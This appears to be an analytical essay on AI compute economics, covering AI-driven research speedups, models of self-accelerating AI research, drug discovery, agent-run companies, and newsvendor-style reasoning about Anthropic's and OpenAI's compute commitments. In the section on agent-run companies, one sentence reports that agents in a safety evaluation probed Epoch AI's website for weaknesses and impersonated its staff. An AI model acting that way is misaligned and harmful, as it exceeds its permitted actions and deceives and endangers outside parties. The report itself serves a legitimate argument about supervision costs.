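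AlphaEvolve also made one component of Gemini's training run 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole run by 1 percent. The component must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, which is the most AlphaEvolve could have saved by speeding it up.

Anthropic tests its models on a similar problem, asking each one to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast six months later. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The problem has a clear score, and the original program leaves a lot of room for improvement. Real training code offers much smaller gains because engineers have already optimised it.

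Developers now use agents for much more than optimising code. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). He guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled roughly every month. If use kept doubling at that rate for a year, the median researcher would use almost $2.5 million of agent work a day, so growth will have to slow soon.

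At $600 a day, an OpenAI researcher uses about $150,000 of agent work in a year of 250 working days. Researchers don't pay for this themselves, so their heavy use is weaker evidence of value than a customer's purchase. There are some signs of a benefit. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had much more compute for experiments by then. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often.

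People still direct much of the agents' work. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and agents do very little high-level planning. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research.

OpenAI's security restrictions in August limited where staff could run Astra. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. The researchers evidently had other experiments worth running, though these were presumably less valuable than the work they had put first.

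Agents currently perform worst relative to people at large budgets. METR (2026) defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which agents and human researchers achieve equal results. Agents do better than people below that budget but worse above it, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. A company that increases an agent's budget tenfold may therefore get less than if it had spent the money on human researchers. If agents outperformed people at every budget across all of frontier AI research, there would be no such horizon, and METR thinks many definitions of automated AI research would then apply.

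### Can AI research speed itself up?

Better AI can help researchers improve the next AI, which can help them even more. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

*r* × *q* × *k* > 1

*r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and *q* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one ECI point. *k* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become *e* times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so *r* is 1. They estimate *k* at 6.5, so *q* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Their rough estimate of *q* is 9 percent, well below that threshold.

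A loop below the threshold still increases the gain from research. If extra compute eventually makes algorithms 10 percent more efficient, this adds 0.6 ECI points. That makes research 5.7 percent more productive, which eventually leads to another 5.7 percent gain in efficiency. Each further round is smaller, and together they raise the total gain to about 26 percent. A developer that raised its research share would gain more ECI points than it would without the loop, but the upper limit on its lead in months would not change.

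The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve and how many ECI points are gained from ten times as much compute, both of which are uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and the gain from compute may be closer to 9 points than to Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15. The next table shows how much each ECI point would have to raise research productivity, assuming research effort still triples each year.

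| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | If tenfold compute adds 15 ECI points | If tenfold compute adds 9 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 15% | 26% |
| 10-fold a year | 7% | 12% |

Only the 7 percent threshold is below the estimated current productivity gain of 9 percent. The assumptions behind that threshold are hard to believe, because they imply that tenfold better algorithms would add 15 ECI points a year. That is more than the total recent rise of 14 points, before counting the effects of larger training runs and longer answers. The more plausible combinations of assumptions all put the threshold above current productivity gains, though a threshold of 12 percent would be only slightly above them.

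An acceleration could begin and then stop, because AI may greatly improve some algorithms while leaving others almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts". If two processes each use half of a developer's training compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total compute use falls by only about half. Any further improvement to that process would save almost nothing.

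The odds are higher in the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Making agents more efficient is like hiring more research staff, except that it doesn't help with tasks only people can do. AI can take on some of those tasks as it becomes more capable, but if there are too few agents, they will be spread thinly across the work.

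The next table gives total research capacity with a fixed human staff, relative to that staff working alone. It uses Tadepalli's formula and his elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which means that one kind of research task can't easily replace another.

| AI research labour, relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | × 4.3 | × 11 |
| 100 times | × 5.5 | × 68 |
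| Unlimited | × 5.9 | × 366 |

The return to a very large compute budget for research agents depends mainly on what share of research tasks they can do. Buying more compute to run agents increases AI labour, just as making them more efficient does. When AI can do only half of the tasks, increasing the AI workforce from ten to 100 times the size of the human workforce raises research capacity by about a quarter. When AI can do 90 percent of them, the same increase raises capacity about sixfold.

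In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research on capability and efficiency both exceed 1. The return is the number of times capability or efficiency, suitably measured, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, based on published estimates of algorithmic progress. Both estimates have wide ranges that extend below 1. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent.

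The 49 percent figure is probably too high as a forecast. The model covers only the compute that runs research agents, and leaves out the possibility that developers run short of compute for experiments or training. It also relies on software and research tasks with known completion times, which may be easier to automate than choosing a research direction. Better data could change the estimate a great deal, because the acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

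### Drug discovery

Patel used drug discovery as an example of work that more intelligence could improve. Most drug candidates fail in trials because they don't work well enough in patients. Suppose trials cost an average of $100 million per candidate and one in ten candidates succeeds, so each successful drug costs $1 billion. If AI raised the success rate to one in five, a company could spend another $100 million per candidate on compute without increasing the cost of each successful drug.

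The number of trials limits how much compute would be useful here. American regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year. If one candidate in five succeeded, 50 approvals would require 250 candidates, and spending $100 million on compute for each would come to $25 billion a year. That is half of what OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. A larger budget would be worthwhile only if AI raised the success rate further, found more valuable drugs or allowed many more trials.

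Clinical trials so far suggest that AI helps find safe molecules, but there is less evidence that it helps find effective ones. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 percent passed phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is close to the historical average. The phase II sample was small, and many of the molecules predated today's AI models.

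Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the most encouraging individual cases. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's biological target and the molecule itself. In a 12-week trial that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so the benefit still has to be confirmed in a larger trial.

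A good drug candidate can earn its developer billions before it reaches the market. In 2023 Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger had found with the help of large-scale computer simulations of molecules. The drug later succeeded in two late-stage trials. Computation can therefore help produce a very valuable drug, although the developers in this case relied heavily on physical simulation and did not use a language model to design it.

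No drug designed mainly by AI had gone on sale by the end of 2025, so income from such drugs is still speculative. Even if a drug works, a company that needs a return of 10 percent a year and waits eight years for its first sales must earn $2.14 for each dollar it spends on compute today. Faster trials would therefore make AI-designed candidates more valuable. AI might help design them, but it cannot make patients respond sooner.

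### Companies run by AI agents

Patel argued that AI geniuses could get around slow corporate adoption by founding their own companies. In an early test, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. It sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money over about a month. Newer models with better tools did better in a second phase, but the customers were mostly Anthropic employees, so the results are poor evidence about real markets.

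Steinberger's project is closer to Patel's idea. His team of three uses its 100 agents to review code, look for security flaws, write fixes and attend meetings. If an engineer costs $16,000 a month, the agents would have to do the work of 81 engineers to justify the $1.3 million bill, or of 19 at the cheaper rate. OpenClaw is free software and OpenAI paid the bill, so the team has not had to show that the agents' work is worth that much.

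Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic had revenue of roughly $14 million per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Agents may have raised productivity at both companies, but both also spend far more on compute per employee than most businesses do, so their high revenue per employee doesn't show that agents can run a company.

Agents would also need people to supervise them, because their owner is likely to pay for any harm they do. In October 2026, agents in a safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Supervision brings back the checking costs in the break-even example and limits how many agents a small team can run.

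If agents learned to run companies reliably, the first owners to use them would probably soon face imitators. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could support billions of agents running on efficient open models. The companies most likely to repay a very large compute budget would own something that competitors' agents could not easily copy, such as a patent or a factory.

### Mathematics

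AI now contributes to research in mathematics. According to Epoch AI, 6 percent of the preprints that mathematicians posted in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

Mathematical results earn almost nothing directly, because mathematicians publish their theorems freely and nobody can patent a theorem. Mathematics research budgets are also small compared with AI compute spending. The mathematics division of the US National Science Foundation has spent roughly $250 million a year, about half a percent of OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026.

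Waiting also makes sense for a mathematician with a limited budget. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a proof that takes $1 million of compute today will cost about $77,000 next year. A company racing to release a product might pay the higher price, but getting a proof a year earlier is rarely worth the extra $923,000.

A developer can still have commercial reasons to spend compute on mathematics. Mathematical problems help train models to reason, and better reasoning helps sell the model for other work. Some results also lead to faster algorithms. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. However, the savings Google reported came from AlphaEvolve's work on scheduling and training code.

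## How much compute should a company order before it knows demand?

A developer that earns $3 from each dollar of serving compute should order enough to have a 67 percent chance of covering all its customers' demand, or 80 percent if its researchers can make some use of the surplus. It should order less if a bad forecast could bankrupt it, which was Amodei's reason for not buying $1 trillion of compute a year. Anthropic has since committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, but the payments run until 2045. Anthropic could pay most of what is due by the end of 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing now.

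### A boom that comes a year late

Developers order compute one to two years ahead because suppliers need that long to build data centres, connect them to the grid and install chips. Some order further ahead. Anthropic expects $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips between 2028 and 2031, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

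Amodei told Patel that Anthropic entered 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing tenfold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to order the compute to serve that demand a year in advance, and Amodei put the cost at $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then reached only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. The table shows how far revenue would fall short if growth were slower.

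| Yearly growth | Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | 100% |
| 5-fold | $50 billion | $250 billion | 25% |
| 3-fold | $30 billion | $90 billion | 9% |

Tenfold growth that came a year late would be almost as bad. Annualized revenue would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028, so the company would take in about $390 billion that year and lose $610 billion. The $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised from investors by June 2026, according to figures quoted by thezvi, would cover about the first two months of those losses.

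The example is harsher than necessary because it sets compute spending equal to forecast revenue, so the company makes nothing even if the forecast is right. In Amodei's stylised profit model, $2 of compute supports $3 of revenue, so $1 trillion of revenue would require $667 billion of compute. Revenue of $800 billion would then leave a surplus. A one-year delay would still cost the company about $280 billion, which few investors could replace at short notice.

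Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows how hard demand is to forecast. Its run rate reached $80 billion in October, according to Sacra, slightly ahead of the tenfold path that Amodei had thought too risky to plan for. But its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. At that pace, revenue would grow about 4.7-fold in a year, close to the fivefold rate in the table.

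### The standard formula

Suppose each unit of capacity costs *c* and brings in *p* if a customer uses it. If no customer needs it, the company gets a fallback value *r* from some other use. Ordering one more unit gains *p* − *c* if demand is high enough and loses *c* − *r* if it isn't. Let *F* be the chance that the capacity already ordered will cover demand. Another unit is worth ordering as long as

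(1 − *F*)(*p* − *c*) > *F*(*c* − *r*)

so the company should stop when

*F* = (*p* − *c*)/(*p* − *r*)

Economists call this the newsvendor model, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. If *p* is $3, *c* is $1 and surplus compute is worth nothing, *F* is 67 percent, so the company should order any capacity it has at least a one-in-three chance of needing. If the surplus is worth $0.50 to research, *F* rises to 80 percent, and a one-in-five chance is enough.

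A research value of $0.50 per dollar of compute is plausible. Suppose a company with $100 billion of compute expected customers to use half of it, but they use only a quarter. It earns $75 billion in revenue and has $75 billion of compute left for research. If the value exponent β is 0.5, 1 percent more research compute ($0.75 billion) raises revenue by half a percent ($0.375 billion), or $0.50 for each added dollar.

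When surplus capacity is worthless, *F* equals the gross margin. This helps explain Amodei's remark that margins are "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little". By this measure, a company with OpenAI's 2025 margin of 33 percent should order much more cautiously than one with Anthropic's early 2026 margin of 85 percent. But both figures are averages, and the last customers to arrive may pay less than the first.

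The next table converts these probabilities into compute orders. "Uncertain by a factor of 2" means demand has about a two-in-three chance of falling between half and twice the median forecast.

| Revenue per dollar of capacity | Fallback value | Chance of covering demand | Order, if demand is uncertain by a factor of 2 | Order, if uncertain by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $0 | 33% | 0.7 times the median | 0.6 times the median |
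| $3 | $0 | 67% | 1.3 times the median | 1.8 times the median |
| $3 | $0.50 | 80% | 1.8 times the median | 3.2 times the median |

When margins are high, greater uncertainty about demand is a reason to order more compute. Demand could turn out to be many times the forecast, and the company loses more money on each missed sale than on each idle chip.

### Adding the risk of bankruptcy

The bottom right-hand order in the table, at 3.2 times the median forecast, is reckless because a company that places it loses cash about half the time. If demand is a quarter of the median, which is fairly common with this much uncertainty, revenue covers less than a quarter of the bill. The newsvendor model doesn't account for the risk of bankruptcy, because in it a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as bad. That works for a newspaper seller, who orders every morning and can make up for bad days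 on good ones, but an AI developer could go bankrupt from a single order.

One can add this risk to the formula. Let *V* be the value of the business to its owners and *h* the increase in the chance of bankruptcy from ordering one more unit. Then

*F* = (*p* − *c* − *hV*)/(*p* − *r*)

Suppose the business is worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation when it listed in November 2026, and each extra $10 billion of compute raises the chance of bankruptcy by half a percentage point. The expected loss from each extra $10 billion is then $5 billion, or $0.50 per dollar ordered. This lowers *F* from 67 to 50 percent, or from 80 to 60 percent if researchers can use the surplus. If the chance of bankruptcy rises by a full percentage point instead, *F* falls to 33 and 40 percent, respectively.

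A company with good prospects has more reason to be careful about how much compute it orders than one with little future to lose. Using spare chips for research does little to reduce the risk of ordering too much, because the company has to pay its suppliers long before a better model brings in any revenue.

The danger is greater when customers can leave but the developer is still bound by its compute commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch. Amodei told Patel that business customers are less fickle than consumers. But they can still leave quickly. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, have been pushing their staff to use in-house tools.

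### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, excluding equipment leases, according to Tom's Hardware. With leases and newer contracts, the total reached $900.9 billion in the 10 November filing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)), and about half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

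The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

The table combines the terms that Tom's Hardware compiled with later amounts from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
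| Broadcom | 161.2 | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 47.2 | May 2033 | Only on a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | Only on a breach, or for late or poor delivery |
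| Lambda | 41.3 | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

About $214 billion of the total, or 24 percent, is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and regulatory approval, according to Infobae. The rest is much firmer. Anthropic must pay its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves the capacity idle, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These terms protect Anthropic if the chips arrive late, but not if demand develops later than expected.

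A rough stress test shows how far these orders are from Amodei's trillion-dollar example. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion until the end of 2030, it would take in about $290 billion over those 17 quarters and owe $452 billion for compute. Its other costs, excluding a one-off charge for donations, would add about $95 billion if they also stayed the same, leaving a shortfall of nearly $260 billion.

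Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, and expected to raise $84.6 billion from its share sale. Together these would cover all but about $30 billion, and leaving the SpaceX contract would probably close that gap. So Amodei still looks right, at least until 2030, that things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in financial trouble, though it has another $449 billion to pay after 2030.

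### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI is relying more heavily on future growth. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By July, a presentation prepared for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Part of the 43 percent increase may come from including infrastructure, since the February figure covered only compute.

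In the same presentation, revenue grows from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At a constant growth rate, revenue would total $760 billion over the five years, less than the compute bill alone. OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash over the period, $27 billion less than it had forecast in May, even though the compute plan had grown since February. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction.

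If OpenAI's growth came a year late, it would lose about $314 billion of revenue by 2030. Unless it could cut its spending, it would burn nearly $600 billion of cash instead of $278 billion. Amodei's warning about being off by a single year therefore applies fairly strongly to OpenAI, though the company could change planned spending more easily than spending it has already contracted for.

### Renting at short notice

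A company that orders too little can sometimes rent more later, which makes caution less expensive because it pays a higher price instead of losing the sale. Suppose short-term capacity is always available and costs 50 percent more than capacity under a long contract. If surplus capacity is worthless, the company should sign long contracts only for capacity it is at least 67 percent likely to need. That threshold would be 33 percent if it had no other way to serve those customers. If surplus is worth $0.50, the threshold is 50 percent with short-term rental and 20 percent without it.

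If Anthropic's short-term compute carried that premium in the third quarter, ordering too little added about $1.7 billion to its costs, equal to a tenth of its revenue. The extra expense was unwelcome, but the company could afford it. Non-cash charges of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations contributed as much to its $567 million operating loss as the extra compute costs did, according to Rijo.

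The full cost of ordering too little was probably higher, because Anthropic still couldn't serve everyone. Hindustan Times reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival programming tool, has risen tenfold since early August. Some Codex users may have switched from Claude because it was short of capacity, and they may not come back.

SpaceX supplies this market, renting to Anthropic part of the data centres it runs for its own Grok models. The original deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). They later expanded it to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year, which is almost as much as Anthropic's entire annual compute bill at its third-quarter rate.

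SpaceX evidently thought renting out those chips was worth more than any other use of them, including training Grok. Hindustan Times treats the rental as an example of the short-term compute that reduces Anthropic's margins. If SpaceX earns more per chip than a long contract would pay, the fallback value of its spare capacity at least equals its cost. In the newsvendor model, such a company should order enough to cover any possible demand.

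That conclusion would be a mistake, because *r* should measure what spare chips are worth when demand disappoints, and SpaceX found a tenant during a shortage. If demand for AI fell short across the industry, many developers would try to rent out chips at once, and the price would drop just when they needed the money. Anthropic could also end its rental with 90 days' notice, so the rent is much less secure than it looks from the headline sum.

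### Limits on supply and finance

Amodei told Patel that one reason not to sign $10 trillion of contracts for mid-2027 was simply that nobody could produce that much compute. The same limit rules out his $1 trillion example. He estimated that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so $1 trillion a year would pay for 67 to 100 gigawatts, but he expected the whole industry to build only 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027.

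Electricity is one reason supply can't expand faster. New data centres may require grid connections, network upgrades and additional power plants. In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has reportedly committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators. Ordering early therefore also secures a place in the queue. The newsvendor model omits this benefit because it assumes that suppliers will deliver whatever a company orders.

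Lenders also limit how much compute a company can order. In October 2026, four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if the equipment sold for 40 percent of that amount, Broadcom would pay another 32.5 percent and the lenders would lose the remaining 27.5 percent.

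The lenders evidently didn't want to rely on resale value alone. The chips are Google's specialised ones, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said they are riskier to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. The fallback value of Anthropic's Broadcom leases is therefore probably lower than that of SpaceX's Nvidia chips.

Some of Anthropic's funding also becomes more expensive or harder to get if its revenue disappoints. It can pay for part of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of notes at 9 percent interest, which compounds instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent, and a billion dollars deferred for five years would grow to $1.84 billion instead of $1.54 billion. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest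 on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A late boom would therefore reduce Anthropic's income and its access to money at the same time, making bankruptcy more likely than the revenue shortfall alone would suggest.

### Do modest orders reveal doubt?

Patel thought Amodei's orders were too small for someone who expects a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. He estimated that Anthropic would be spending about $100 billion a year on compute by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should want far more by then. Amodei said Patel's numbers were too small but would not give better ones. Patel's estimate looks fairly accurate so far. Anthropic's existing commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, although it will presumably sign more contracts.

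The size of an order reflects how likely the company thinks customers are to pay for the capacity soon after it arrives. That requires much more than the arrival of genius-level AI. Amodei gave about a 50 percent chance that such AI would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three. He was less sure how quickly revenue would follow, and said it could take one year, two years or conceivably five.

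Suppose he saw a 50 percent chance of the geniuses by the end of 2027 and, if they arrived, a 30 percent chance that they would earn enough within a year to fill the extra capacity. The chance of needing that capacity would then be 15 percent. This is below both of the newsvendor model's thresholds, 33 percent if surplus capacity is worthless and 20 percent if it is useful, even before accounting for the risk of bankruptcy. A modest order for 2027 is therefore consistent with sincerely believing that transformative AI was probably close.

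The delay between capability and revenue is a reasonable concern. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that many large companies still use AI only for basic tasks and have little of the infrastructure they would need for more. It also notes that Anthropic has to predict both when customers will want capacity and when suppliers will deliver it.

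Patel's argument is stronger for later years, because Amodei expected the industry to be earning trillions of dollars before 2030. Amodei answered partly with his forecast of 300 gigawatts for the whole industry in 2029. If Anthropic bought a quarter of that, it would spend $750 billion to $1.1 trillion a year, six to ten times the average of its existing commitments. Amodei's industry figures show that he expected a huge build-out, but not how much of it he planned for Anthropic to buy.

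Anthropic also appears to expect slower growth. It reportedly forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which would mean roughly doubling its revenue each year from 2026. That is still more than Amodei's slowest scenario would suggest for a single company. Anthropic is also about to sell shares, so it has good reason to give investors a forecast it can beat.

With lead times of one to two years, Anthropic has until about 2028 to order most of the compute it would need in 2030. If Amodei still says then that he is confident trillions in revenue are imminent, and suppliers and lenders can support much larger orders, continued restraint would be real evidence of doubt.
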